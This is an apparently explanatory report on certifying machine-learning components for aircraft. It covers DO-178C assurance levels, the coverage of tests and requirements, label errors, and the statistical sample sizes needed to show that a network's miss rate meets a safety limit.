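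DO-178C gives no credit for any of this, as a defender of low-level exemptions could point out. At level D, nobody has to review the detailed design of ordinary software, so on paper an assessor treats both components as closed boxes. But programmers read requirements and look at one another's code even when no standard requires it. Some of simple software's good record probably comes from these habits, which have no equivalent in developing a network.

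### Scoring the evidence instead

Sridhar and colleagues offer a less demanding way to judge components at level D. Their "assurance profile" combines automated checks and human reviews into a score out of 100. Assessors score each activity, calculate a weighted sum for each of four processes, and then calculate a weighted sum of those four results. A total of 90 or more counts as optimal assurance, 80 to 90 as strong, 70 to 80 as moderate, 60 to 70 as limited, and anything below 60 as insufficient.

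The researchers tried the method on Air Sight, a system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft.

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

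Air Sight was assessed as having moderate assurance and meeting the criteria for level D. Yet its quality assurance score of 52.5 would be insufficient on the same scale. The low marks came from weak monitoring after certification, weak audits and users' difficulty interpreting the system's decisions in fast-changing scenes. Good results elsewhere offset the low marks.

Averages always allow this kind of compensation, which can even offset a skipped activity. Robustness testing is a quarter of the verification score, which is 35% of the total. If the team had done no robustness testing and scored zero for it, the total would have fallen by about eight points to 66.6, still above "insufficient". Under DO-178C, by contrast, a missing test against a high-level requirement leaves an objective unmet, however good the documentation is.

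The score also does not show whether the component meets its allocated requirement, which is what matters to a system engineer. When Sridhar and colleagues added random noise to the images, Air Sight found 75% of the vehicles, and they judged the loss compared with clean images to be minimal. Whether missing a quarter of the vehicles is acceptable depends on what the aircraft's designers allocated to the component. It would meet a 30% limit on misses but far exceed a 5% limit, and the total score would be 74.7 in both cases.

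The profile is more useful for finding weak spots. A manager who sees 52.5 beside 90.0 knows where to send people next without adding the scores together. The researchers also propose repeating the certification if the data in service shift by more than 30% or performance falls below a set threshold, which addresses changes that a one-off test would miss.

### What a separate demonstration costs

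Premise 4 is about cost, but neither Dmitriev and colleagues nor Sridhar and colleagues give figures. Its plausibility depends on what "a separate demonstration" involves. If it meant a new test campaign for each requirement, few projects at low assurance levels could afford it, but for a learned component it often means going back to results the team already has.

In the example of the 10,000 obstacles, the developer has already paid for the images, the labels and the test run. Sorting the results by size and distance might take an afternoon. The same images can also help verify other requirements, such as the limit on false alarms or the accuracy of reported positions.

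Verification costs more when the existing data contain too few relevant cases. If the requirement covers wet runways at dusk and the test set has 12 such images, collecting more means closing a runway, putting objects on it and waiting for rain. That expense may be hard to justify for a component whose failure would only be a nuisance. Instead of skipping the requirement, the system engineers could accept weaker statistical evidence at DAL D, use simulated images for part of the test, or exclude wet runways at dusk from the ODD and have the system flag those conditions.

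The four premises therefore justify less work at low levels, but they don't justify dropping the link between requirements and tests. A developer at DAL D can reasonably use fewer test cases, have the same engineer as author and checker, and leave out some of the supporting analysis. EASA's decision to keep DA-10 in every column seems about right. The argument for keeping the link would be weaker if general tests caught nearly all the faults deliberately planted in learned components.

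### Grading in other industries

Standards for cars, factories and medical devices all require more work as the possible harm increases, but they differ in how they measure harm and how they treat numbers.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D. D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers choose the level from three factors: how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

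The third factor makes the assumption about human response explicit. For a failure that could kill and that may occur in everyday driving, the level is ASIL D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, ASIL C if at least 90% but fewer than 99% could, and ASIL B if at least 99% could. Overestimating drivers' ability can lower the level by one or two steps. Aviation engineers make similar judgements when they decide that a crew would notice a failure, but they have no fixed percentages for their colleagues to challenge.

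ISO 26262 "highly recommends" requirements-based testing of software at all four levels, so a developer who leaves it out has to justify the alternative. The higher levels add other methods, such as injecting faults. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles and uses the existing ASIL scale instead of adding its own. Developers refine the safety requirements allocated to the AI system and argue, with evidence about data and testing, that the system meets them.

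IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sets numerical failure targets for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 4 function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate for hardware, but for software they mostly follow tables of recommended techniques that become more demanding with each level, as premise 2 would predict. Functional testing is highly recommended even at SIL 1. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only fault correction, so it doesn't settle whether a learned component may carry out a safety function.

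The medical standard, IEC 62304, comes closest to a test of the stronger conclusion. It has three classes: A, where software can't contribute to unacceptable harm; B, where it could cause a non-serious injury; and C, where it could cause death or serious injury. The original 2006 edition did not require system testing for Class A software. The 2015 amendment reportedly requires manufacturers to test even Class A software against all of its requirements. The amendment also lets manufacturers consider safeguards outside the software when choosing a class. Some software that could contribute to an injury can therefore be in Class A because another device would prevent the harm, which strengthens the case for testing it.

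| Standard | Grades, from lowest to highest | Tests against requirements at the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (airborne software) | D to A | Required for high-level requirements |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | ASIL A to D | Highly recommended |
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | SIL 1 to 4 | Highly recommended |
| IEC 62304 (medical software) | A to C | Reportedly required since 2015 |

The agreement among these standards is weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be, because ISO 26262 was adapted from IEC 61508. The standards also grew out of experience with conventional software. Still, they offer no precedent for exempting the lowest graded level from tests against requirements, and the one industry that began with such an exemption appears to have dropped it.

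### Arguing from properties instead of objectives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has explored an approach that doesn't start from a list of graded objectives. It launched the Overarching Properties initiative in 2016 to find a minimal set of properties that would justify certifying any product that had them. Delseny and colleagues list the three that remained in 2019:

- **Intent.** The defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. For the runway camera, half a metre and 1,000 metres must be the right figures.
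- **Correctness.** The implementation does what the defined functions call for under foreseeable operating conditions. The camera must actually find those objects in the weather and light it will meet.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Correctness includes verifying the allocated requirements. None of the three definitions mentions an assurance level, so a developer would need some evidence that even a DAL D component meets its requirements before claiming correctness for it. Severity would presumably affect how much evidence a reviewer wants, which reintroduces premise 1 less explicitly.

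Paul and colleagues turn the properties into structured arguments for neural networks. The arguments rest on premises that need their own evidence, and they connect details such as training data, accuracy and robustness with the hazards of the whole aircraft. The researchers first developed the arguments for a DAL D system, where a failure would have had only minor consequences and the operating conditions were fairly simple. They considered this a limited trial for those reasons, so they revised the arguments for a hypothetical DAL A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after landing.

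Innocuity is hard to demonstrate for a learned component. In ordinary software, an engineer can find and delete a function that no requirement calls for. A network has no such separable parts, since the weights that help it recognise a suitcase on the runway may also make it react to a shadow. The developer has to look for unwanted behaviour instead, which no finite set of tests can rule out.

Delseny and colleagues consider the three properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance, but they see an opportunity to refine them into a specific set for machine learning. A list of objectives also lets developers know in advance what they must deliver, whereas with a free-form argument they may learn only at the end that the authority finds a premise weak. Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance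 for software that existing standards can't cover. The FAA sponsored their study, but the study does not represent FAA policy.

### Credit for a net safety benefit

A component's assurance level depends on the harm it could do by failing, with no credit for the accidents it could prevent by working. EASA may be preparing to change this. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, describes a one-level reduction for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no component could go below a set minimum level.

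EASA's other publications do not confirm the proposal. In its announcement of the draft, EASA does not mention a reduction. In its September paper, EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit but says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Issue 02 rules out any such reduction for items inside an ML constituent.

To illustrate the case for such a rule, suppose that a runway camera would prevent ten collisions over ten million flights and cause one accident through a false alarm. If the work for a higher assurance level delays the camera by three years, people will die in collisions it would have prevented, and the extra rigour is unlikely to save as many lives. Premise 1 leaves out the harm of delay because it covers only the harm of failure.

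On the other hand, the estimate of ten prevented collisions depends on the camera finding obstacles as well as its developer believes, which the developer checks by verifying the allocated requirements. A reduction that weakened this verification would also weaken the evidence for the benefit used to justify it. EASA could avoid this circularity by relaxing other objectives, such as some of the documentation, and keeping the requirement tests at the original level.

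The proposal could also affect which products reach the market. If a net safety benefit lowered an item from DAL B to DAL C, the item would come within EASA's current limit, provided that EASA applied the limit to the reduced level.

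## How conventional software testing works and where it fails for a learned model

Aviation requires certain tests at every assurance level from D to A. Engineers developed these tests for software that people write and can read, and they are harder to write and interpret for a trained model.

### From a requirement to tested code

The runway warning system contains ordinary software as well as a neural network. One small program decides whether to sound the alert, and it has to stay silent at high speed, where a false alarm could be hazardous. Suppose the limit is 80 knots. Under DO-178C, engineers would develop and test this program roughly as follows:

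1. They write a high-level requirement: the program sounds the alert when the network reports an object on the runway and the aircraft is moving at 80 knots or less. A reviewer compares this with the system requirements.
2. They add low-level requirements, which settle the details a programmer needs. One might be that the program treats a missing or impossible speed reading as a high speed.
3. A programmer writes the code. Its core is a single line: if there is an object and the speed is at most 80, sound the alert.
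4. The team records which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. It also records the links in the other direction, from each piece of code to the requirement that called for it.
5. Testers derive normal-range tests from the requirements. An object at 60 knots should set off the alert, and an object at 120 knots should not. They also test at 80 and 81 knots, because programmers easily write "less than" where they mean "at most".
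6. Testers add robustness tests with abnormal inputs, such as a speed of minus 5 knots or no speed at all.

The expected result of each test follows from a requirement, so testers can write it down before they run anything.

In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C one level at a time. At level D, the reasoning rests on two claims: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements, with reviews of the design and tests of the code against it. Level B adds a few checks, such as whether the design suits the target computer, and requires many of the existing checks to be done independently. All the additions at level A concern how confident the developer can be in the evidence.

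Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents seldom explain why a given set of objectives is enough. This makes it harder for engineers to replace activities they can't carry out on a learned component, because they need to know what each activity was for. Structural coverage is one of the few cases where the documents give a reason.

### What structural coverage is for

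Once the requirements-based tests are complete, engineers measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain this practice for DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. They stress that coverage is a measure, not a kind of testing. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than to reach particular lines of code, then check which code those tests did not exercise.

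Suppose the alert program also contains a branch that mutes the alert when a maintenance switch is on, and no test reached it. If the testers overlooked a requirement about maintenance, they add a test. If the function is necessary but nobody wrote the requirement, the engineers write one. Or a programmer may have added the branch for convenience on the test bench and forgotten to remove it, and it could silence the alert in flight. Tests derived from requirements would probably never reveal this last mistake, because no requirement mentions the switch.

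Requirements alone also can't determine which tests the code needs. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors a stop light. One programmer checks whether the red lamp is on, while another checks that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. Both versions satisfy the requirement, but the second contains two conditions that could each be wrong.

DO-178C uses three measures of coverage. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the test in an if-statement, has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. The alert program's decision has two conditions, "object on the runway" and "speed at most 80 knots". Suppose the programmer typed "or" between them instead of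 "and":

| Level at which the measure first applies | Measure | Tests that would satisfy it | Do the tests expose the "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Statement coverage | Object at 60 knots | No |
| B | Decision coverage | Object at 60 knots; no object at 120 knots | No |
| A | MC/DC | Object at 60 knots; object at 120 knots; no object at 60 knots | Yes |

With "or", an object at 120 knots sets off the alert, so the level A tests fail, as they should. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, while testing every combination doubles the number of tests with each added condition. For a decision with ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests for MC/DC and 1,024 for every combination.

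Hayhurst and colleagues regard statement coverage as a minimal requirement at best. It is also the only one of the three measures that applies at DAL C, the highest level at which EASA currently accepts a learned component on an aircraft. A developer can easily achieve the required coverage at that level, but the result gives almost no information about the model.

### Verification methods for the whole system

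Engineers have more methods to choose from when verifying the system than when verifying its software. The contents of *ARP-4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010) list inspection or review, analysis, modelling, testing or demonstration, and similarity or service experience. The current edition is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

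For the runway warning system, an engineer could inspect the camera's mounting against the drawing. Analysis could show that the worst-case delays of the camera, network and loudspeaker total at most one second. For a test, the team would put an object on a runway and time the alert. If the same loudspeaker had flown for ten years in another aircraft, the manufacturer could cite that record.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* concludes that developers can meet the system-level objectives for learned components by standard methods, because those objectives treat a component as a closed box. That seems right for testing, but inspection and service experience provide less evidence. An inspector cannot tell from a network's weights whether it will find a suitcase. Service experience is scarce, since *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat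 and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft did not yet incorporate AI components. Even a good service record would apply only to one set of weights, and retraining can change all of them.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

DO-178C requires links between requirements and code that can't be established for a trained model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives two reasons. A model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single parameter. The model also builds intermediate representations of its input that people can't interpret.

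An unexplained branch in the alert program is suspicious because every other branch has an explanation. In a network, every weight is unexplained.

Researchers have proposed two ways to fill the gap. Luettig and colleagues use data in place of low-level requirements. Engineers refine the high-level requirement into requirements for data and performance, and then into specific data sets, statistics and training settings. Reviewers can then check, for example, that images of wet runways exist and that each one traces to a condition in the ODD. But a network doesn't necessarily do what its training images illustrate, and Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between the specified requirements and the model's behaviour.

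The other proposal, which Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used at DAL D, treats the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Under either proposal, a developer would have to agree on other evidence with the authority at DAL C, where low-level requirements need both review and test coverage.

### Requirements without a complete definition

Tracing also depends on a precise requirement. A tester can check any speed against "at most 80 knots", but "detect aircraft" doesn't settle whether to count an aircraft hidden behind a hangar except for the tip of its tail, a glider lying in pieces on a trailer, or a full-size aircraft painted on a billboard. Engineers can write a rule for each of these cases, but no list of rules will cover everything a camera might see. If they could write a complete definition of an aircraft in terms of pixels, they could probably program it and would not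 need a network.

In practice, the example images supply much of the definition. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024) lists as an open question whether anyone can extract an actionable specification from a data set. Neogi recommends starting standards work with functions that already have such specifications and that engineers know how to build and assure by traditional means.

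Some learned components come closer to this than others. ADIMA, an experimental system built by Luettig and colleagues, identifies which coloured LED is connected to an aircraft computer by measuring the LED's voltage at different currents and comparing the curve with laboratory data. A tester who connects a red LED knows that the correct answer is "red". But a wiring mistake could connect a motor or a sensor instead, so ADIMA also has to recognise when the device is not an LED. The category "not an LED" is as open-ended as "aircraft", and Luettig and colleagues consider mistaking another device for an LED even once potentially catastrophic, because the system might drive the wrong device and start a fire.

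An incomplete requirement is also harder to notice than a missing test. If nobody considered whether a flat sheet of plastic counts as an object on the runway, no test will cover it, and requirements coverage analysis will show nothing missing.

### Expected results that come from labels

Software engineers call the source of a test's expected result its oracle. The alert program's oracle is the requirement, which any tester can apply, while the network's is usually a label that somebody attached to an image. People who label thousands of images make mistakes, especially on small, distant or blurred objects, which the network also tends to get wrong.

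These shared mistakes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the test images contain 210 small, distant obstacles, but the labellers noticed only 200. The network finds 190 of those 200 and none of the ten that the labellers missed. Its measured miss rate is 10 in 200, or 5%, which just meets the requirement used earlier. Its true miss rate is 20 in 210, or about 9.5%. If a better network found the ten unlabelled obstacles, the test would count them as ten false alarms.

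Developers can reduce label errors by having two people label each image separately and examining the disagreements. They can also put objects at surveyed positions on the runway, so that the expected result comes from a measurement instead of someone's judgement of an image. Durand and colleagues expect teams to keep correcting labels during development, and they recommend recording every version of the data and labels. That record matters because correcting a label in the test set can change a result even if the model stays the same. If engineers recheck only the images on which the network failed, they will remove the label errors that lower its score and leave those that raise it.

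A few learned components avoid this problem because they reproduce something engineers already have. For example, researchers have trained networks to reproduce the large tables of a collision-avoidance system in much less memory. The table supplies the expected output for every entry, so nobody has to label data. If the table is wrong, the network will be wrong too, but checking the table is a matter of validation.

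### One passing test and its neighbours

Testers can't try every input even for ordinary software, so they use one test to represent many. For example, if the code shows that a program treats all object speeds up to 80 knots alike, a test at 60 knots also covers 59 and 61. Tests at 80 and 81 knots check the only point where the program's behaviour changes.

A network has such boundaries too, but nobody can see where they lie. A network that finds a suitcase in one image may miss it when the sun is slightly lower or the camera has shifted by a few pixels. Durand and colleagues describe this local instability, in which a small change in the input greatly changes the output, as a major failure mode of machine-learning models. Attackers can exploit it. Durand and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely to alter how a whole airport appears to a camera, but small variations also arise in normal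 operation.

Physical behaviour is continuous, so engineers can infer a lot about a metal bracket from a few load tests. Neogi contrasts this with learned components, for which limited testing can't provide compelling evidence about all conditions. Neogi adapted the comparison from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software in general, so the weakness isn't unique to learned components. Developers of conventional software compensate by reading the code to see which inputs it handles in the same way. With a neural network, they have to rely on many more tests or on mathematical analysis of a whole region of inputs.

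### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how little structural coverage reveals. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and produces an output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A programmer would write it once, as an if-statement, and use it for both neurons.

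A single test with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 achieves the coverage that aviation requires at level A. For the first neuron, the sum is 1, so the if-statement's condition is true and h1 is 1. For the second, the sum is −1, so the condition is false and h2 is 0. The output is 1. The test runs every statement and evaluates the decision as both true and false, which completes statement and decision coverage. Because the decision contains only one condition, the test also completes MC/DC.

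The result depends little on what the network has learned. The network has six weights: two on x1, two on x2, and two that combine h1 and h2 into y. With x1 at zero, the weights on x1 have no effect, and the output weights are used only after the last if-statement. The test would achieve full coverage whatever values these four weights had. The two weights on x2 do matter, because at this input they are the sums that ReLU receives. Coverage is complete as long as one of them is positive and the other is not. If both were positive, the if-statement's condition would never be false, and the team would need a second test.

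In a network with thousands of neurons, nearly any image will make some neurons' sums positive and others negative. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. They conclude that a developer can meet the structural coverage objectives for a network, but that doing so does not meaningfully measure how thoroughly the tests exercised it.

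### Neuron coverage and its rivals

The experiment comes from *DeepXplore*, a 2017 paper by Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana that proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 900 of 1,000 neurons do so, neuron coverage is 90%.

The two-neuron network shows both the attraction and the weakness of the idea. With the threshold at zero, the input (0, 1) activates only the first neuron, so neuron coverage is 50% while code coverage is complete. The new measure correctly indicates that the test left something out. Adding the input (1, 0) activates both neurons and brings it to 100%. But suppose training had gone wrong and produced h2 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2):

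| Input (x1, x2) | Intended output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |

The faulty network passes both tests, with complete code coverage and complete neuron coverage, and gives a wrong answer at (2, 1).

A stricter measure would require tests to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons. This network has four such combinations, and covering them all would expose the fault. For instance, the input (0, −1) activates only the second neuron and gives −3 instead of −1. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each neuron, so 20 neurons can have more than a million and 50 can have more than a quadrillion. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed criteria of intermediate strictness. They adapted the idea behind MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers, so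 that a test has to show how a change in one neuron affects another.

The evidence on whether neuron coverage is a useful test measure is mixed. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues generated inputs that raised neuron coverage and on which several similar models disagreed, and found thousands of wrong behaviours in networks trained on five data sets. This is good evidence for the search method but weaker evidence for the measure, because the search also looked for disagreements directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure itself in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by comparing generated test sets with higher and lower neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and favoured some output classes over others. Luettig and colleagues likewise report that treating neurons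 as the equivalent of lines of code doesn't give the same coverage of behaviour, and they consider it an open question how to measure whether testing is sufficient.

Structural coverage is meant to reveal missing tests, missing requirements and unintended functions, which helps explain these results. If a line of code is untested, an engineer can read it and decide whether a test or a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there. An inactive neuron can't be read this way, but the team can search for an image that activates it and may discover a kind of scene that the tests left out. Neuron coverage therefore has some use for finding missing tests. It doesn't help much with missing requirements or unintended functions, because a neuron that contributes to unwanted behaviour may be active in every test.

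Measuring coverage of the operating conditions is more promising. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a version of this. Suppose the runway camera's ODD has six conditions, such as visibility and sun angle, each divided into four ranges. There are 4,096 combinations, too many to photograph well, but only 240 ways to pair a range of one condition with a range of another. Each image covers 15 of these pairs. If no test image has both a low sun and a wet runway, the measure shows that this pair is missing, and the team knows what to photograph. The method can't reveal a condition that nobody thought to put in the ODD.

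More recent aviation work has concentrated on performance and data quality. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described their draft standard as performance-based, equating safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted levels of error. They rely on a systematic development process to limit unintended behaviour at system level. Paul and colleagues' 2026 arguments for a DAL A system draw on similar evidence. For now, a developer would do better to give an authority this kind of evidence, along with coverage of the ODD, than a high neuron-coverage figure.

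### Why a frozen model is deterministic

A machine-learning model whose weights no longer change is deterministic. It is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so the two-neuron network returns 1 for the input (0, 1) every time. Durand and colleagues state that the supervised models they consider always give the same output for the same input. People often attribute the difficulties above to machine learning being non-deterministic. Delseny and colleagues, for example, call learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. This describes much training, which often starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, but not a model with fixed weights.

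A network gives the same result every time it processes the same image, so the uncertainty is in which images the camera will encounter. When engineers say that a network misses 2% of obstacles, they mean that 2% of the obstacles the camera encounters appear in images that the network always misses. Engineers therefore need different images to estimate the miss rate, because rerunning the same one, even 1,000 times, adds no evidence. They can also reproduce any failure exactly if they recorded the input, which makes it much easier to investigate.

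The computer can still introduce small variations. Some processors add long lists of numbers in an order that changes from run to run, and rounding can then alter the last digits. If a score is very close to the detection threshold, this may change the result. Conventional numerical software has the same problem, and developers can deal with it by keeping the order of operations the same.

For certification, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither. A model can be correct in this sense and still miss obstacles, as long as it misses no more than the requirement allows.

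### What carries over unchanged

Much of a learned component is ordinary software, and conventional testing works on it as well as ever. The code that runs the network multiplies, adds and applies simple functions such as ReLU, so testers can run it on small sets of numbers and check the results by hand. If a programmer had written ReLU so that it returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of −1, the input (0, 1) would give 0 instead of 1 and expose the mistake. Structural coverage also helps, because it can reveal an untested branch in the software that crops the image or converts scores into positions.

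Tests of timing, memory and interfaces also carry over. A tester can measure whether the constituent responds within 0.6 seconds without knowing what the weights mean. Dmitriev and colleagues see no difference between learned and conventional components in tests of compatibility with the target computer. Luettig and colleagues see no need to change the development approach or certify the hardware again if the model runs on existing avionics hardware, in a section of the computer that already isolates programs from one another. Such hardware has limited computing power and memory, which may rule out larger networks.

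The table compares the two kinds of component at each step, using the alert program and the obstacle-finding network as examples.

| Step | Conventional: the alert program | Learned: the obstacle-finding network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Exact conditions for sounding the alert | A permitted miss rate within the ODD, with "object" partly defined by examples |
| Low-level requirements | Details from which a programmer can write code | No readable equivalent; data sets or the model itself take their place |
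| Code | People can review all of it | People can review the inference code but can't interpret the weights |
| Traceability | From each requirement to code and tests, and back | From requirements to data, tests and the model as a whole, but not to single weights |
| Normal-range tests | A few values for each range, and its boundaries | Many images from across the ODD |
| Robustness tests | Missing or impossible values | Also blur, glare, noise and unfamiliar scenes |
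| Expected results | Worked out from the requirement | Labels or physical measurements, which may be wrong |
| Passing | Every test gives the expected result | Errors stay within the permitted rate |
| Structural coverage | Reveals missing tests, missing requirements and unintended code | Does the same for the surrounding code but reveals almost nothing about the weights |
| Repeating a test | Same result | Same result if the weights and the order of operations are fixed |
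| Timing, memory and interfaces | Tests on the target computer | The same tests |

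## Testing against a numerical requirement

A learned component passes its tests if its error rate stays within a permitted limit. Somebody has to derive that limit from the safety assessment, and how they derive it affects what the tests must show.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

EASA wants developers to connect a model's performance measures to the safety assessment, but its guidance does not explain how. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the example of an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The system can also brake on its own, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots still have to watch for the signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure,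 with a permitted probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Pai gets from this figure to a target for the network as follows:

1. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system. Missed signs receive 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, which leaves 2×10⁻⁴ for each, or one missed sign in 5,000.
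2. The component examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images.
3. Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images. The probability of missing the sign altogether is then the sum of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i) for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
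4. This sum reaches 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

A network that misses 10% of images gives a sum of about 5×10⁻⁵, so the network could be used in a component that misses about one sign in 20,000.

The result is sensitive to the design. Pai reports that an earlier study of the same system used a rougher approximation, required only five detections and let the network miss up to 19% of images. The binomial formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴ for those values, which is twice the target.

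Pai also assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, that processing them adds nothing harmful, and that no other object in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. The analysis leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

One of the derived requirements looks too strict. It limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 18.7%, which allows two misses but not three. A network with a 10% chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would break this limit in about 11% of sets, even though the component can confirm a sign with up to six misses.

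### When misses occur together

The assumption of independent images matters most, and it is false because all 12 images show the same sign in the same light. In the example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s². Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds to collect the images.

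Suppose one sign in ten has faded paint, and the network misses these signs in every image but always finds the others. Its miss rate per image is 10%, as required, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the binomial formula serves only to set requirements and that the developer must verify all of them on realistic, correlated data. One of them is the original limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, and a test against that limit would expose the problem with faded signs. Pai also argues that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". That is true of the whole set but not of the 10% figure alone. The 10% figure gives a training team an early indication of whether its network is good enough, but it cannot replace tests of complete approaches to signs.

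### How many tests show that a limit is met

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the developer picks n large enough to make this at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 10⁻³ requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and Pai's limit of 2×10⁻⁴ requires about 15,000 approaches to signs without a failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser scanners, gives the same formula and describes it as necessary but not sufficient.

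The 95% means that a component exactly at the limit would pass such a campaign only one time in 20. A component that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be within the limit, because that probability also depends on how good such components usually are.

If the developer is willing to accept some failures, the campaign has to be longer:

| Failures accepted | Tests for 10⁻³ | Tests for 10⁻⁵ | Tests for 10⁻⁷ |
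|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 63 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1.05 million | 105 million |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1.7 million | 170 million |

A component whose true failure probability is below the limit is more likely to pass a longer campaign that allows some failures. Suppose the limit is 10⁻³ and the component's true failure probability is half that. It has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, but about a 76% chance of failing at most ten times in 17,000.

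The developer has to choose the row before testing starts. A team that plans for 3,000 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 gives a bad component two chances to pass, which raises the probability of passing a component exactly at the limit from 5% to nearly 8%. The team also cannot retrain the network to correct the failure and keep the earlier results, because retraining may change its behaviour on images it used to get right.

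### Measuring a miss rate

For a requirement such as "at most 5% missed", the developer usually wants an estimate of the miss rate and a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error without assuming anything about the true rate. With n independent samples, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. If the network misses 2% of obstacles in the test, its true miss rate is between about 0.6% and 3.4%.

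Pai uses the same inequality to estimate how many images the braking system needs. Pai sets the margin of error at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the required miss rate of 10% and the maximum of 12.4%. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding that margin gives 26,393 images.

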